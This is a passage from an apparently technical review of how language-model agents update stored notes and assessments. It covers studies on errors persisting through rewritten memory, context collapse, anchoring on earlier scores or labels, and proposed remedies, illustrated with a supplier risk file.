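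*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) examines whether false statements persist once they are in memory, which is a separate question from how many true ones disappear. An error can reach later turns of a conversation through the updated memory or through later questions that it has affected, and the paper separates these two routes. Errors persisted over several turns, and the memory route usually contributed more. Some errors stayed in memory without showing up in the model's replies, so checking only the replies would miss them. Repairing the memory worked better than repairing the questions alone, and repairing both removed nearly all of the remaining effect. This is more direct evidence that early mistakes survive than coherence scores or translation chains offer, although the paper doesn't compare running summaries with merged or single-pass summaries.

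Repairing an old summary sometimes works less well than replacing it. In *Detect, Remask, Repair*, Zou, Horvitz and colleagues (2026) had a small model summarise the first half of a text, then either repaired that summary using the whole text or wrote a new one. Their main repair method finds the words most likely to be wrong and replaces only those. The scores below measure how well the whole text supports each summary, with 1 as the maximum.

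| | Old summary | Repaired | Written again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversations | 0.851 | 0.879 | 0.826 |
| News events with later reversals | 0.543 | 0.690 | 0.860 |

In the conversations, most of the old summary was still right, and the best results came from repairing only the 25% of summaries that looked most doubtful. Repairing all of them lowered the score to 0.858. In the news events, which the researchers had generated so that later reports overturned earlier ones, writing a new summary from scratch was clearly better. A repair method that used more computation reached 0.784, but it chose among several attempts using the same score that the researchers reported. All the repair methods could read the full text, including the part that the old summary covered. An ordinary update of the supplier file, made without that earlier text, would probably find fewer of the mistakes.

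## Rewriting, appending and deleting stored notes

An update can change only part of a stored assessment. If the supplier file is a list of notes, the model can add a note about April's deliveries, delete one that no longer matters, or reword an existing one. *In-place rewriting* means replacing existing stored text with new wording. Knowing which of these operations does harm is useful because a designer can forbid any of them.

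The most detailed evidence comes from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that write down lessons from solved tasks and consult them on later ones. These lessons have to help with new tasks, whereas a verdict on a supplier has to be true of one company, but the update works the same way as in the supplier file.

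### A stream of puzzles

The researchers' main test, ARC-AGI Stream, uses puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The model sees examples and writes a short program that applies the rule. Each rule combines one of six ways of picking out objects, such as taking the largest or those inside a frame, with one of seven changes, such as recolouring or shifting them. Puzzles that pick out objects in the same way form a family. The researchers know each puzzle's family, so they can tell when a note mixes families up.

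In the experiments below, the model receives correct solutions along with the puzzles, so the evidence log contains no mistakes. In the one-pass condition, it reads the whole collection and writes all its notes at once, as in full recomputation. In the streamed condition, it gets the puzzles one at a time or in small batches and revises its notes each time. It then attempts puzzles with all the notes in its prompt.

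GPT-5.4 wrote notes on 19 puzzles that it had already solved without notes. It solved 18 of them with one-pass notes, but only 10 with notes it had streamed through ten times. (The paper gives 54% as the failure rate in one place and as the success rate in another. Ten out of 19 fits the second.) Over ten repeats the gap was smaller, and the model solved an average of 70.0% with one-pass notes and 55.8% with streamed ones. Some decline from 100% was likely anyway, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model had just solved, and some of those successes were probably lucky.

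A larger comparison covers 33 puzzles and ten runs per condition. An epoch is one trip through the whole stream.

| Notes | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one epoch | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten epochs | 38.5% | 20 |

The averages varied by about five points from run to run, so the drop after ten epochs is much larger than the noise. The first row is 33 by construction, because Zhang and colleagues chose puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of its runs without notes. Luck still can't explain the fall to 22, because a model that solves a puzzle half the time has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing it ten times in a row.

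After one epoch the average solve rate had hardly changed, but the model failed a third of the puzzles on every attempt, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The notes made it more reliable on some puzzles and wrong every time on others. The common practice of running a model several times and comparing the answers can catch random mistakes, but it would not catch those that recur in every run.

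Other tests gave similar results. In a simulated online shop, the success rate was 20% without notes, 64% with notes drawn from 8 examples, and 20% again with notes drawn from 128. In simulated household tasks, notes written from a stream of examples scored 17 to 38 points lower than notes written from the whole collection at once.

### Which part of the update does the damage?

Zhang and colleagues consider three possible causes. The model may lose information when it first turns a puzzle into a note, its old notes may distort how it reads the next puzzle, or it may spoil good notes by rewriting them. To tell these apart, they ran the same stream of puzzles but restricted the updates in different ways. The model updated its notes after each of 400 puzzles, then attempted 50 new ones.

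| What the update could do | Old notes visible | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite (the default) | Yes | 43.2 |
| Add only | Yes | 50.0 |
| Add and delete | Yes | 64.0 |
| Add only | No | 70.0 |
| No notes, raw records kept instead | – | 76.6 |

With neither notes nor records, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6, so 400 default updates left it barely better off than an empty memory.

The table only partly supports the paper's conclusion that in-place rewriting is the most damaging single step. Moving from the default to add-only gains 6.8 points, which is no more than the default's standard deviation across ten runs. Hiding the old notes then gains another 20.0 points, so on this comparison, letting the model see its old notes does about three times as much damage as letting it change them.

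The add-and-delete version is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. Both it and the default allow deletion, so they differ only in whether rewriting is allowed, and banning rewriting raised the score by 20.8 points. The add-only version also bans deletion, and that ban seems to lower the score. Rewriting and visible old notes therefore look about equally harmful, and their ranking depends on which rows one compares. The three restricted versions appear to have been run only once each. With 50 test puzzles, each puzzle is worth two points, so small gaps between versions are weak evidence.

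When the model received eight puzzles at a time, and so made 50 updates instead of 400, banning rewriting still raised accuracy from 47.8 to 56.0, or to 66.0 with deletion allowed. Hiding the old notes no longer helped: halfway through the stream, the model scored 56 with them hidden and 58 with them visible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that old notes bias how the model reads new material but also show where it belongs, and that the bias builds up with each update. A model that can't see its notes also repeats itself. At this batch size it wrote nearly five times as many notes, which eventually overflowed the prompt, so hiding notes is useful for diagnosing the problem but impractical as a remedy.

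Larger batches helped even when the model could rewrite its notes freely. The default scored 59.0 with 32 puzzles at a time. Chang and colleagues' book summaries were also better with fewer, larger updates.

The model may have lost almost nothing except working code when it wrote up each puzzle once, without looking at earlier notes. The evidence that information is lost at this step is the gap between the score with notes, 70.0, and the score with raw records, 76.6, but those records contained working code. When the records described the solutions in words, as the notes do, the score was 70.4.

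### Choosing records instead of rewriting them

Working in steps is not harmful in itself. In another test, the models wrote no lessons and only chose which records to keep, either a batch at a time or in one pass over the whole collection. Across ten comparisons on shopping, household tasks and everyday apps, selecting a batch at a time scored higher in four, lower in four and the same in two. With this method, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 11 points higher on the app tasks and 11 points lower on the household tasks than it did with a single pass.

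A bad choice in this procedure loses a record but doesn't change the wording of the others, so later steps don't build on distorted text. The records were themselves summaries, but a model had written each of them only once. For the supplier file, this suggests having the model choose which sentences from the monthly reports to keep at each update, such as March's sentence about the disputed invoices, instead of paraphrasing the file again. The pump maker would still need to keep the reports, in case the model discards a sentence in April that matters in September.

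### How good notes go bad

Zhang and colleagues traced one note through a run of 200 puzzles. It began as a sound lesson about puzzles with a frame: erase the frame and everything outside it, keep the objects inside, and sometimes mirror them. In a later version, the last step was sometimes to change the objects' colour, and by the end it was sometimes to shift them. The core of the lesson survived, but each new variant replaced the previous one instead of being added to it. A supplier file could lose information the same way if "late because of a strike" replaced "late because of the carrier" when both had happened.

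One of the three types of failure the paper identifies is grouping records that don't belong together. When the model had to write lessons after every batch, it often merged puzzles from different families, although it eventually sorted them correctly when it was free to keep raw records. In one run, after ten passes through 19 puzzles from all six families, the only note left was about objects inside a frame. When GPT-5.4 was then given a puzzle whose rule was to erase everything of one colour, it followed the note and produced an empty grid. Without notes, it solved that puzzle on all ten test grids.

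Notes can also lose the conditions under which they apply. In the household tasks, one note began as advice on how to examine one object with the help of another. After 200 updates, it had become advice to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal, which would apply to any task. Its vote count had risen from 28 to 99. The system added a vote whenever the model edited the note and never reset the count when the meaning changed, so the count was not a reliable measure of the note's value. A confidence rating in a supplier file could likewise remain after the statement it described had been rewritten.

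The third type is fitting the examples too closely. After seeing many similar puzzles, the model still solved those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations. This matters less for a supplier file, because it doesn't have to apply to other suppliers.

Repetition can also crowd out useful notes. In another household run, a small model, GPT-5-nano, updated a good set of notes 200 times. By the end, 21 of the 38 notes contained the same advice about switching on a desk lamp, though only a sixth of the test tasks required it. The largest model that used the notes solved 41 of 48 tasks with the original set, 22 with the final set and 19 with no notes.

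### Stronger models and longer prompts

A better model might manage its notes more carefully. Zhang and colleagues let four models freely inspect, revise and delete their notes through OpenCode, a coding agent. The scores below are percentages of 50 puzzles.

| Model | No notes | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
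| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models finished below their best score, but some decline was almost guaranteed because the best of several noisy measurements is partly luck. The score without notes is a fairer comparison. After 400 steps, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each ten points below it, GLM 5.2 was level with it, and Claude Sonnet 5 was eight points above it. Giving models control over their notes therefore did not reliably keep the notes useful.

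Models can also do worse because their prompts are long. To test this, the researchers padded the prompt with randomly chosen puzzles. Increasing the padding from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens of puzzles without solutions lowered GPT-5.5's score by 2.2 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.6. When the padding included solutions, increasing it from about 251,000 to 733,000 tokens lowered the scores of three models by at most 2.2 points. None of these drops was statistically significant. The test doesn't cover the effect of the first 99,000 tokens, but length is still an unlikely cause, because the raw records are longer than the notes and produced higher scores.

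A prompt found by an automatic optimiser helped somewhat, raising accuracy with tenth-epoch notes from 47.9% to 66.3%. It told the model to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and to work from the puzzle's examples first. That advice is harder to follow when the model is updating the supplier file, because it doesn't have the old reports.

### Changing one note at a time

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues for controlled updates. Its system, ACE, stores notes as a list of separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled. One model call attempts a task, another draws lessons from the result, and a third turns the lessons into a few new items. Ordinary code then merges these into the list, so the model never has to reproduce the notes it isn't changing. A further step removes near-duplicates.

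The design is meant to prevent "context collapse", in which a model that rewrites all its notes suddenly throws most of them away. The paper's example is Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system that rewrites everything at each step, running on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved with no notes.

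Zhang, Lin and colleagues saw a similar collapse in the household tasks, where one update merged 50 notes into one. Their largest test model then solved 24 of 48 tasks, down from 37 but still more than the 19 it solved without notes. Neither paper reports how often such collapses happen. A simple program could catch them by rejecting any update that shrinks the file by more than, say, half.

Most of ACE's benefit comes from changing its notes item by item instead of rewriting them in full. On the standard AppWorld tasks, the average score was 53.3 without notes, 56.9 with full rewriting and 70.3 with itemised changes. On average, even the fully rewritten notes did not lower scores.

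ACE also depends on feedback on whether its answers were right. On a test of labelling figures in financial reports, the model scored 70.7% without notes. Updating the notes after each question raised this to 76.7% when ACE received the correct answers and lowered it to 67.3% when it didn't.

ACE had mixed results in the tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues. On AppWorld, it was the best method for Claude Haiku 4.5, scoring 74%, compared with 68% without notes. On the household tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, it averaged 75.3%, compared with 51.6% without notes and 91.1% with all the raw records. In a longer AppWorld test with the same model, ACE ended 50 points below its peak, the largest fall among seven systems. With Claude Sonnet 5, it fell 10 points. Keeping items separate stops a model from accidentally damaging good notes, but the model can still add bad ones.

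The protection also covers only the list. *SpecForge* (2026) describes a version of ACE that kept an itemised list of rules and used it to rewrite a whole set of software descriptions at every step. One rewrite broke descriptions that had been entirely correct, lowering the overall score from 0.670 to 0.604, and the system spent much of the next two steps recovering. Similarly, a careful list of facts about the supplier won't protect a good risk narrative if the model rewrites it every month.

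### Rewriting with feedback

Rewriting can also correct mistakes. Lu, Tamo and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-RNN* that a wrong statement stays in append-only notes and later evidence often fails to override it. In their method, the model makes a prediction, receives the right answer and rewrites its notes to correct whatever misled it. They tested this on hospital records, weather data and share prices.

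The hospital task was to predict the main diagnosis at a patient's next admission. Rewriting beat append-only summaries with all ten models tested. Llama 3.1 8B's first-listed diagnosis was right 55% of the time with rewriting, 43% with append-only summaries and 35% with the full history in the prompt. After a wrong prediction, the next one was right 54.8% of the time with rewriting.

However, the append-only method did not receive the same explicit corrections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting. When predictions were judged by another language model instead of being checked against the true diagnoses, Llama's accuracy with rewriting fell to 31%, well below the append-only result. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from reliable feedback. Lu and colleagues also plot performance over only five steps, far fewer than the hundreds of updates in the puzzle stream.

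The pump maker gets this kind of feedback on some of its judgments. If the file includes a prediction of three late deliveries in May, the model can check it against May's report and revise the note behind it. There is no comparable feedback on an estimate of insolvency risk unless the supplier fails.

### When old notes have to go

The puzzle experiments favour keeping everything partly because a correct solution to a puzzle stays correct, whereas facts about people and companies can become outdated. In *TEPA* (2026), a user's preferences reversed during the test. After a full reversal, an agent with append-only memory succeeded 13.8% of the time, against 83.7% with no memory at all. The outdated preferences still matched the topic of each request, so the agent kept retrieving them. Revoking them brought the success rate back to about the level without memory. An append-only supplier file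 would also keep its outdated warning about the single plant.

A model that can delete notes may delete the wrong one. The system in *MEMOIR* (2026) retires outdated facts reversibly and merges notes only when the merged version passes a check. It also keeps the source notes when it writes digests of past sessions.

Checking each change can make some errors very rare. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) trains a model to update memory using this kind of check. An automated judge found a major omission in 8.08% of its updates, a distorted fact in 0.14% and an invented one in 0.01%, all lower rates than for the other methods compared. If each update independently had these error rates, a file updated monthly for a year would have a 64% chance of at least one major omission and about a 2% chance of at least one distorted fact. Omissions are also harder to spot, because someone who reads only the file can't see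 what is missing.

An agent can recover a missing detail if each note links back to its source, as *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) proposes. The paper examines tasks that an agent solved in all three runs without memory but failed with it. A judge model traced 52% of these failures to a stored note that the agent had followed, most often because the note itself was wrong. In one case, the record behind the note contradicted it, so checking the source would have exposed the error.

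Source links don't help when the records themselves are biased. *Memory Contagion* (2026), which responds directly to Zhang, Lin and colleagues, reports that biased records passed on their bias even when the step that turned them into notes was perfect. The effect was detectable when only 20% of the records were biased.

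## Whether an update should see the previous score or verdict

A model updating an assessment needs some record of the earlier evidence, but it doesn't need to see the old conclusion. In June, the pump maker could show the model its notes on the supplier with or without May's estimate of a 70% insolvency risk. Hiding the estimate would stop the model from anchoring on it. If the notes are incomplete, though, the estimate may reflect evidence that the model can't get anywhere else.

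In most experiments on this choice, the model could read all the relevant evidence whether or not it saw the old verdict. Such tests isolate how much an old verdict influences a new one. They also favour hiding the old verdict, because the model loses little by not seeing it.

### Random scores from an earlier round

In their random-score experiment, Kapetanovic and colleagues imitated a system in which a language model grades a text, sends it back for revision if it fails, and then grades the new version. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The plain prompt contained the task, the text and the grading criteria. A second prompt also said that the text was a revision, and the full prompt added an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random from 0 to 3.99. The prior score was always a fail because a text that passes isn't sent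 back for revision.

The table shows how the results changed between the plain prompt and the full one.

| Model | Average grade | Passes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

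The two increases in passes are within the noise. The drop in grades also depended on the type of text, averaging 0.05 for code reviews and about 0.3 for the other three types.

A lower grade doesn't prove that a model averaged the old score into the new one. The researchers took a creative-writing text on which GPT-4.1 had reacted strongly and varied the prior score. The average grade was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 with a prior score, but it made almost no difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. The mention of an earlier failure seems to have lowered the grade regardless of how bad the failure was.

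On a summarisation task, GPT-4.1 did respond to the size of the prior score. Each extra point in the prior score raised the new grade by 0.27. The average grade was 4.25 with no prior score and 3.82 with one. At that rate, a prior score of 1.0 would lead to a grade of about 3.4, and one of 3.9 to about 4.2, which is almost the grade the text got with no prior score. This is roughly what would happen if the model averaged the old score with the grade it would have given otherwise. Two texts are too few to tell which pattern is typical.

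The experiment shows that a grade isn't an independent second opinion if the model has seen the previous one. The models may still have been reasonable to use the scores, since nobody told them that the scores were random, and a genuine failing score would be some evidence that a text is weak.

### Wrong labels in a working system

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns against rules. People had assigned each message one of three labels as the correct answer. An older model, Llama 3 8B, had labelled 219 messages correctly and 222 wrongly. GPT-4.1 then judged all 441 messages again.

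Of the 222 messages the older model had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 (21.62%) when it couldn't see the old label and 25 (11.26%) when it could. Seeing the label cut corrections by about half. But even with the label hidden, GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label for 146 of the 222 messages. Most of the errors that survived therefore can't have come from anchoring, and hiding the label would not have removed them.

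For the other 219 messages, the researchers deliberately supplied a wrong label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without a label. With the wrong label, it changed its answer to match in 17 of the 167 (10.18%), and its accuracy on all 219 fell from 76.26% to 68.49%.

These results may make hiding the old label look better than it would be in practice, because every label that GPT-4.1 saw was wrong. A real system would also show it correct labels, which might have helped with the 52 messages in the second group that it misjudged on its own. Without any labels, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the older model's mistakes but got 52 of the older model's correct answers wrong, so judging everything afresh made the system slightly less accurate. The experiment doesn't show how accurate GPT-4.1 would have been if it had seen all 441 labels, both right and wrong.

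### Risk estimates in intensive care

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested repeated assessments of the same case, using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, estimated each patient's probability of needing one within 24 hours. It made up to four estimates per patient, at 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission. For the independent estimates, the model saw a summary of the patient's measurements over the previous 24 hours. For the carried-forward estimates, it also saw its own previous assessment, with the estimated risk and the reasons for it.

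Excluding each patient's first assessment left 4,580 pairs to compare. The carried-forward estimate had a larger error than the independent one in 46.20% of them, a smaller error in 30.28%, and the same error in the rest. On average, the error grew by 3.62 percentage points. Testing a different outcome, whether patients would need drugs to raise their blood pressure, gave nearly the same split.

Every assessment took place within a day of admission, so the 24-hour summary covered the whole stay and the previous assessment contained almost no evidence that the model couldn't already see. The pump maker's May rating does contain such evidence if the model can no longer read the reports from January to May.

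The model was also very bad at the task. Its AUROC was about 0.54 with either method. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Its average squared error was 0.281 with independent estimates and 0.284 with carried-forward ones, both worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time. An old estimate from such a poor forecaster is of little use, but better forecasters have gained from carrying a belief forward.

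Some of the extra error may also come from a general upward drift. The carried-forward estimates were 9.5 points higher on average, and at most half of the assessments were followed by ventilation within a day. When most outcomes are negative, raising every estimate adds more error than it removes, even if no particular early mistake persists.

Another experiment suggests where the drift comes from. Zeng and Zhang kept the previous assessment fixed and invented new readings for breathing rate, blood oxygen and oxygen supply. A large deterioration raised the estimated risk by 45.2 points on average, while an equally large improvement lowered it by only 25.6. Part of the gap arose because some estimates had more room to rise than to fall, but a gap remained for moderate and large changes after correcting for this. If a model updated the supplier's risk rating in the same way, a bad month followed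 by an equally good one could leave the rating higher than before.

The model did better when the new data repeated the old readings, keeping its estimate exactly the same in 97% of cases. So it rarely counted evidence twice when the prompt made the repetition obvious. A supplier's year-to-date figures would be harder to recognise as a repeat because they mix old deliveries with new ones.

### Changing only the old estimate

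A patient's condition and the previous assessment usually change together, so comparing real cases can't fully separate their effects. Zeng and Zhang therefore ran a version in which they kept the patient's data the same and set only the previous risk estimate to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, leaving the rest of the old assessment blank.

Raising the old estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by an average of 26.18 points. The *prior weight* is how many points the new estimate moves per point of change in the old one, with the evidence held fixed. Fitting a straight line through all five values gives a prior weight of 0.305. For the blood-pressure drugs it was 0.289.

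This is the clearest evidence of anchoring in the section, because nothing in the patient's record supported the invented numbers. But the result is an average for one small model, and in about 30% of cases the five new estimates didn't rise steadily with the old ones. Real assessments also come with reasons, which might make the model rely on the old number more than it did here, where no reasons were given.

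The prior weight doesn't measure every effect of an old score. In the creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 had a prior weight of almost zero, because changing the old score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference to the new score. But including an old score at all lowered the new score by 0.64 points compared with including none. A test that only varies the old score would not detect this drop, so it should also include a version with no old score.

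### How long an early error lasts

The prior weight gives a rough idea of how long an early mistake survives. Suppose that each new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate, with weight w, and what the current evidence suggests, with weight 1 − w. If the true value stays the same, the error e after update t is

e(t) = w × e(t − 1) + new error

where the new error comes from misreading the current evidence. Without any new error, the original one is multiplied by w at each update. It halves after ln(0.5) / ln(w) updates. The table follows an initial error of 40 points. It is an illustration and not a measurement, since Zeng and Zhang measured the weight for a single step and nobody has shown that it stays the same over many.

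| Prior weight | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | After 11 | Updates needed to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.305 | 12.2 | 3.7 | 1.1 | about 0 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 36.0 | 32.4 | 29.2 | 12.6 | 6.6 |

At the weight measured for Qwen3-8B, 0.305, a bad first estimate has nearly gone after three updates. At a weight of 0.9, with monthly updates, almost a third of an error made in January remains in December. New errors also build up more at a high weight. If every update adds 2 points of error in the same direction, the total error levels off at 2 / (1 − w), which is 2.9 points for a weight of 0.305 and 20 points for a weight of 0.9. A model that overreacts to bad news could produce such a steady error.

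A low weight isn't necessarily better. Suppose the supplier makes ten deliveries a month, and the January file wrongly records seven late ones instead of three. The late rate is then 40 points too high. A correct update gives the old figure a weight of 1/2 in February, 2/3 in March and 11/12 by December, because the file covers more deliveries each month. December's rate still counts four on-time deliveries out of 120 as late, so it is 3.3 points too high. A model that always gave the old figure a weight of 0.305 would have removed the error by then, but it would also have lost nearly all the correct information from the first half of the year. This didn't matter for the intensive-care patients, because the model could reread their earlier measurements.

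The formula also assumes that every update uses the full current state, so that the evidence keeps moving the estimate toward the truth. But the false statement about "two unpaid invoices" may remain indefinitely if no later report mentions the invoices, because nothing would contradict it. The model could give the previous risk score little weight and still copy that statement every month.

### Telling the model to ignore the old verdict

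The easiest remedy would be to add an instruction to the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two such instructions on GPT-4.1. In one, they asked the model to analyse the text step by step against each criterion before grading it. In the other, they warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision history. The table shows the results for the summarisation task, with prior scores from 1.0 to 3.9.

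| Prompt | Grade with no prior score | Grade with a prior score | Difference | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Step-by-step analysis raised the grade when there was no prior score but left it almost unchanged when there was one, so the gap between the two grades grew. The prior weight nearly doubled. This is probably because the model could see the old score while writing its analysis and could find reasons that fitted it, but the researchers didn't examine the reasoning, so this is a guess.

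The warning stopped the model from responding to the size of the old score, but seeing a score still lowered the grade by about as much as before. The model also gave higher grades when it was warned but shown no old score, so the rise from 3.82 to 4.04 in grades with an old score doesn't mean that the warning removed half the effect.

The warning worked better on the marketing messages. When the researchers supplied wrong labels for messages that the older model had judged correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy with the warning was 74.43%, the same as without the label. Only 4.29% of correct judgments flipped to the wrong label, compared with 10.18% under the standard prompt. The label may do harm by naming a particular wrong answer, in which case a warning that makes the model disregard the content of the old verdict is enough to protect a choice among labels. A numerical grade can still fall simply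 because the model has been told that the text failed before.

Even on the messages, accuracy was slightly higher with the standard prompt and no label (76.26%) than with the warning. Of the messages that the older model had got wrong, GPT-4.1 with the warning corrected 66 when the old label was hidden and 50 when it was visible. With step-by-step analysis, it corrected 82 with the label hidden and 50 with it visible. Reasoning can therefore help find old mistakes, but much of the benefit disappeared when the model could see the old label.

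Zeng and Zhang had no more success with prompts. When they told Qwen3-8B to form its own estimate from the current data before looking at the old assessment, the pull toward the old estimate fell by 1.4 points, but the new estimates were no more accurate. A warning that the old assessment might be wrong or outdated reduced the pull by a similar amount, but the average error rose by 0.39 points.

A related experiment suggests why such instructions fail. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested two models on 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender in the prompt. Including these details changed GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of "yes"). Telling it to ignore race and gender increased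 the difference to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but the model couldn't work out what it would have said without the details, and it often overcorrected.

The remedy that worked was to ask a fresh copy of the model that had never seen the information. The models could do this themselves through a software tool, but GPT-4.1 used it in only 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender. Unlike an old verdict, race and gender should have had no bearing on these decisions. The remedy still applies to stored assessments, because a system that updates a supplier file can leave out the old rating with ordinary code instead of relying on the model to ignore it.

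### Checking a revision against the new evidence

Zeng and Zhang's remedy, called an evidence-validated longitudinal update (EVLU), keeps the old assessment but limits when it can affect the result. The system makes an independent estimate and a carried-forward one. It then checks how seven measurements, including blood oxygen, breathing rate and blood acidity, have changed since the previous assessment. Each counts as +1 if it has clearly worsened, −1 if it has clearly improved and 0 otherwise. The system adds these up and uses the carried-forward estimate only if the total is large enough and is in the same direction as the difference between the two estimates.

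For example, suppose the independent estimate is 40% and the carried-forward one is 55%. If blood oxygen and breathing rate have both worsened and nothing else has changed, the total is +2. The evidence supports a higher estimate, so the system uses 55%. If both have improved instead, it uses 40%.

| Minimum total, in either direction | Carried-forward estimate used | Share of resulting accuracy changes that were harmful |
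|---|---|---|
| No check | always | 60.4% |
| 1 | not reported | 58.4% |
| 2 | 5.63% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 1.68% | 41.6% |

When the same number of revisions was chosen at random, about 60% were still harmful, so requiring a minimum of 2 did select better revisions. But with that minimum, the system ignored the old assessment more than 94% of the time, and its average error was still slightly higher than with independent estimates alone. A minimum of 3 was even more selective but was not a statistically clear improvement over 2.

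The method also needs an independent estimate every time. Zeng and Zhang point out that the check itself requires no extra model calls, but this is true only if the system has already made both estimates. For the pump maker, the independent estimate would be a full recomputation, which updating is supposed to avoid. A simpler version may still be useful, in which the system flags the file for review if the supplier's risk rating rises while late deliveries, failed inspections and overdue payments have all fallen.

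### Which models anchor less

Researchers disagree about whether models that reason at length before answering are less prone to anchoring. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions with numerical answers. Some prompts first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, as Tversky and Kahneman had done. Others mentioned an unrelated number, such as where a slot machine had stopped. The two reasoning models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, showed clear anchoring on 22% and 25% of questions, and the other nine on 27% to 61%.

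However, most of those nine were far smaller. The largest, GPT-4o, had a rate of 27%, close to the reasoning models' rate, so size or general ability might explain much of the pattern. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) made a closer comparison by pairing reasoning models with similar models that didn't reason, or with the same model with reasoning switched off. The 30 test questions covered six biases, and five of the questions concerned anchoring. All seven models anchored, by 16% of the answer scale on average. The reasoning models were no less biased overall, and longer reasoning didn't reduce anchoring.

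Kraishan's results don't completely refute the idea. Qwen3-thinking, a reasoning model, was the least anchored of the seven, and five questions are too few to detect small differences. The models also did little reasoning. GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 tokens whatever limit the researcher set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than 620. Instructing the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions, but only by 1.5% of the scale, which was not quite statistically significant.

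More recent models seem to resist irrelevant numbers well. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models high and low numbers that supposedly came from a random-number generator, then asked factual questions. On Jhang's index, 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means the answer moved in full proportion to it. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average scores, while Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95. GPT-6.1 Sol already knew many of the answers in a preliminary test, which may explain some of its resistance.

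Zeng and Zhang's prior-weight experiment also used Qwen3-8B, so 0.305 may be too high for a current leading model. All eight models in their wider comparison were small or medium-sized, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Carrying the old assessment forward increased each model's average error by 0.4 to 3.6 points. The larger Qwen and Mistral models had a better balance of helpful and harmful changes than the smaller ones, but the larger MedGemma model's balance was slightly worse than its smaller version's.

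A model that ignores random numbers may still follow an old verdict. In the grading experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the most capable models, and its grades shifted the most. A previous judge's score looks relevant, and a capable model may be right to use it. Jhang's test therefore provides little evidence of how GPT-6.1 Sol would treat last month's risk rating, and none of these studies measured how much weight a current leading model gives to a previous assessment.

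Confidence may matter as much as the choice of model. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, cite earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident, even if wrong, and were swayed when they were unsure, even if right. If so, a supplier's insolvency risk is more vulnerable to anchoring than its late rate, which the model can calculate from the delivery records. In their own tests of two 7–8 billion parameter models, training to follow instructions increased anchoring in Qwen2.5 and had mixed effects in Llama 3.1. They also found that tracing the models' internal connections explained the anchor's influence better than singling out individual components, so there may be no single part of a model that one could switch off to prevent anchoring.

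### Hiding the rating but keeping the facts

Hiding an old answer can make a model too easy to persuade. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. The models then received advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy, and answered again. The researchers left the model's first answer visible in half of the tests and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

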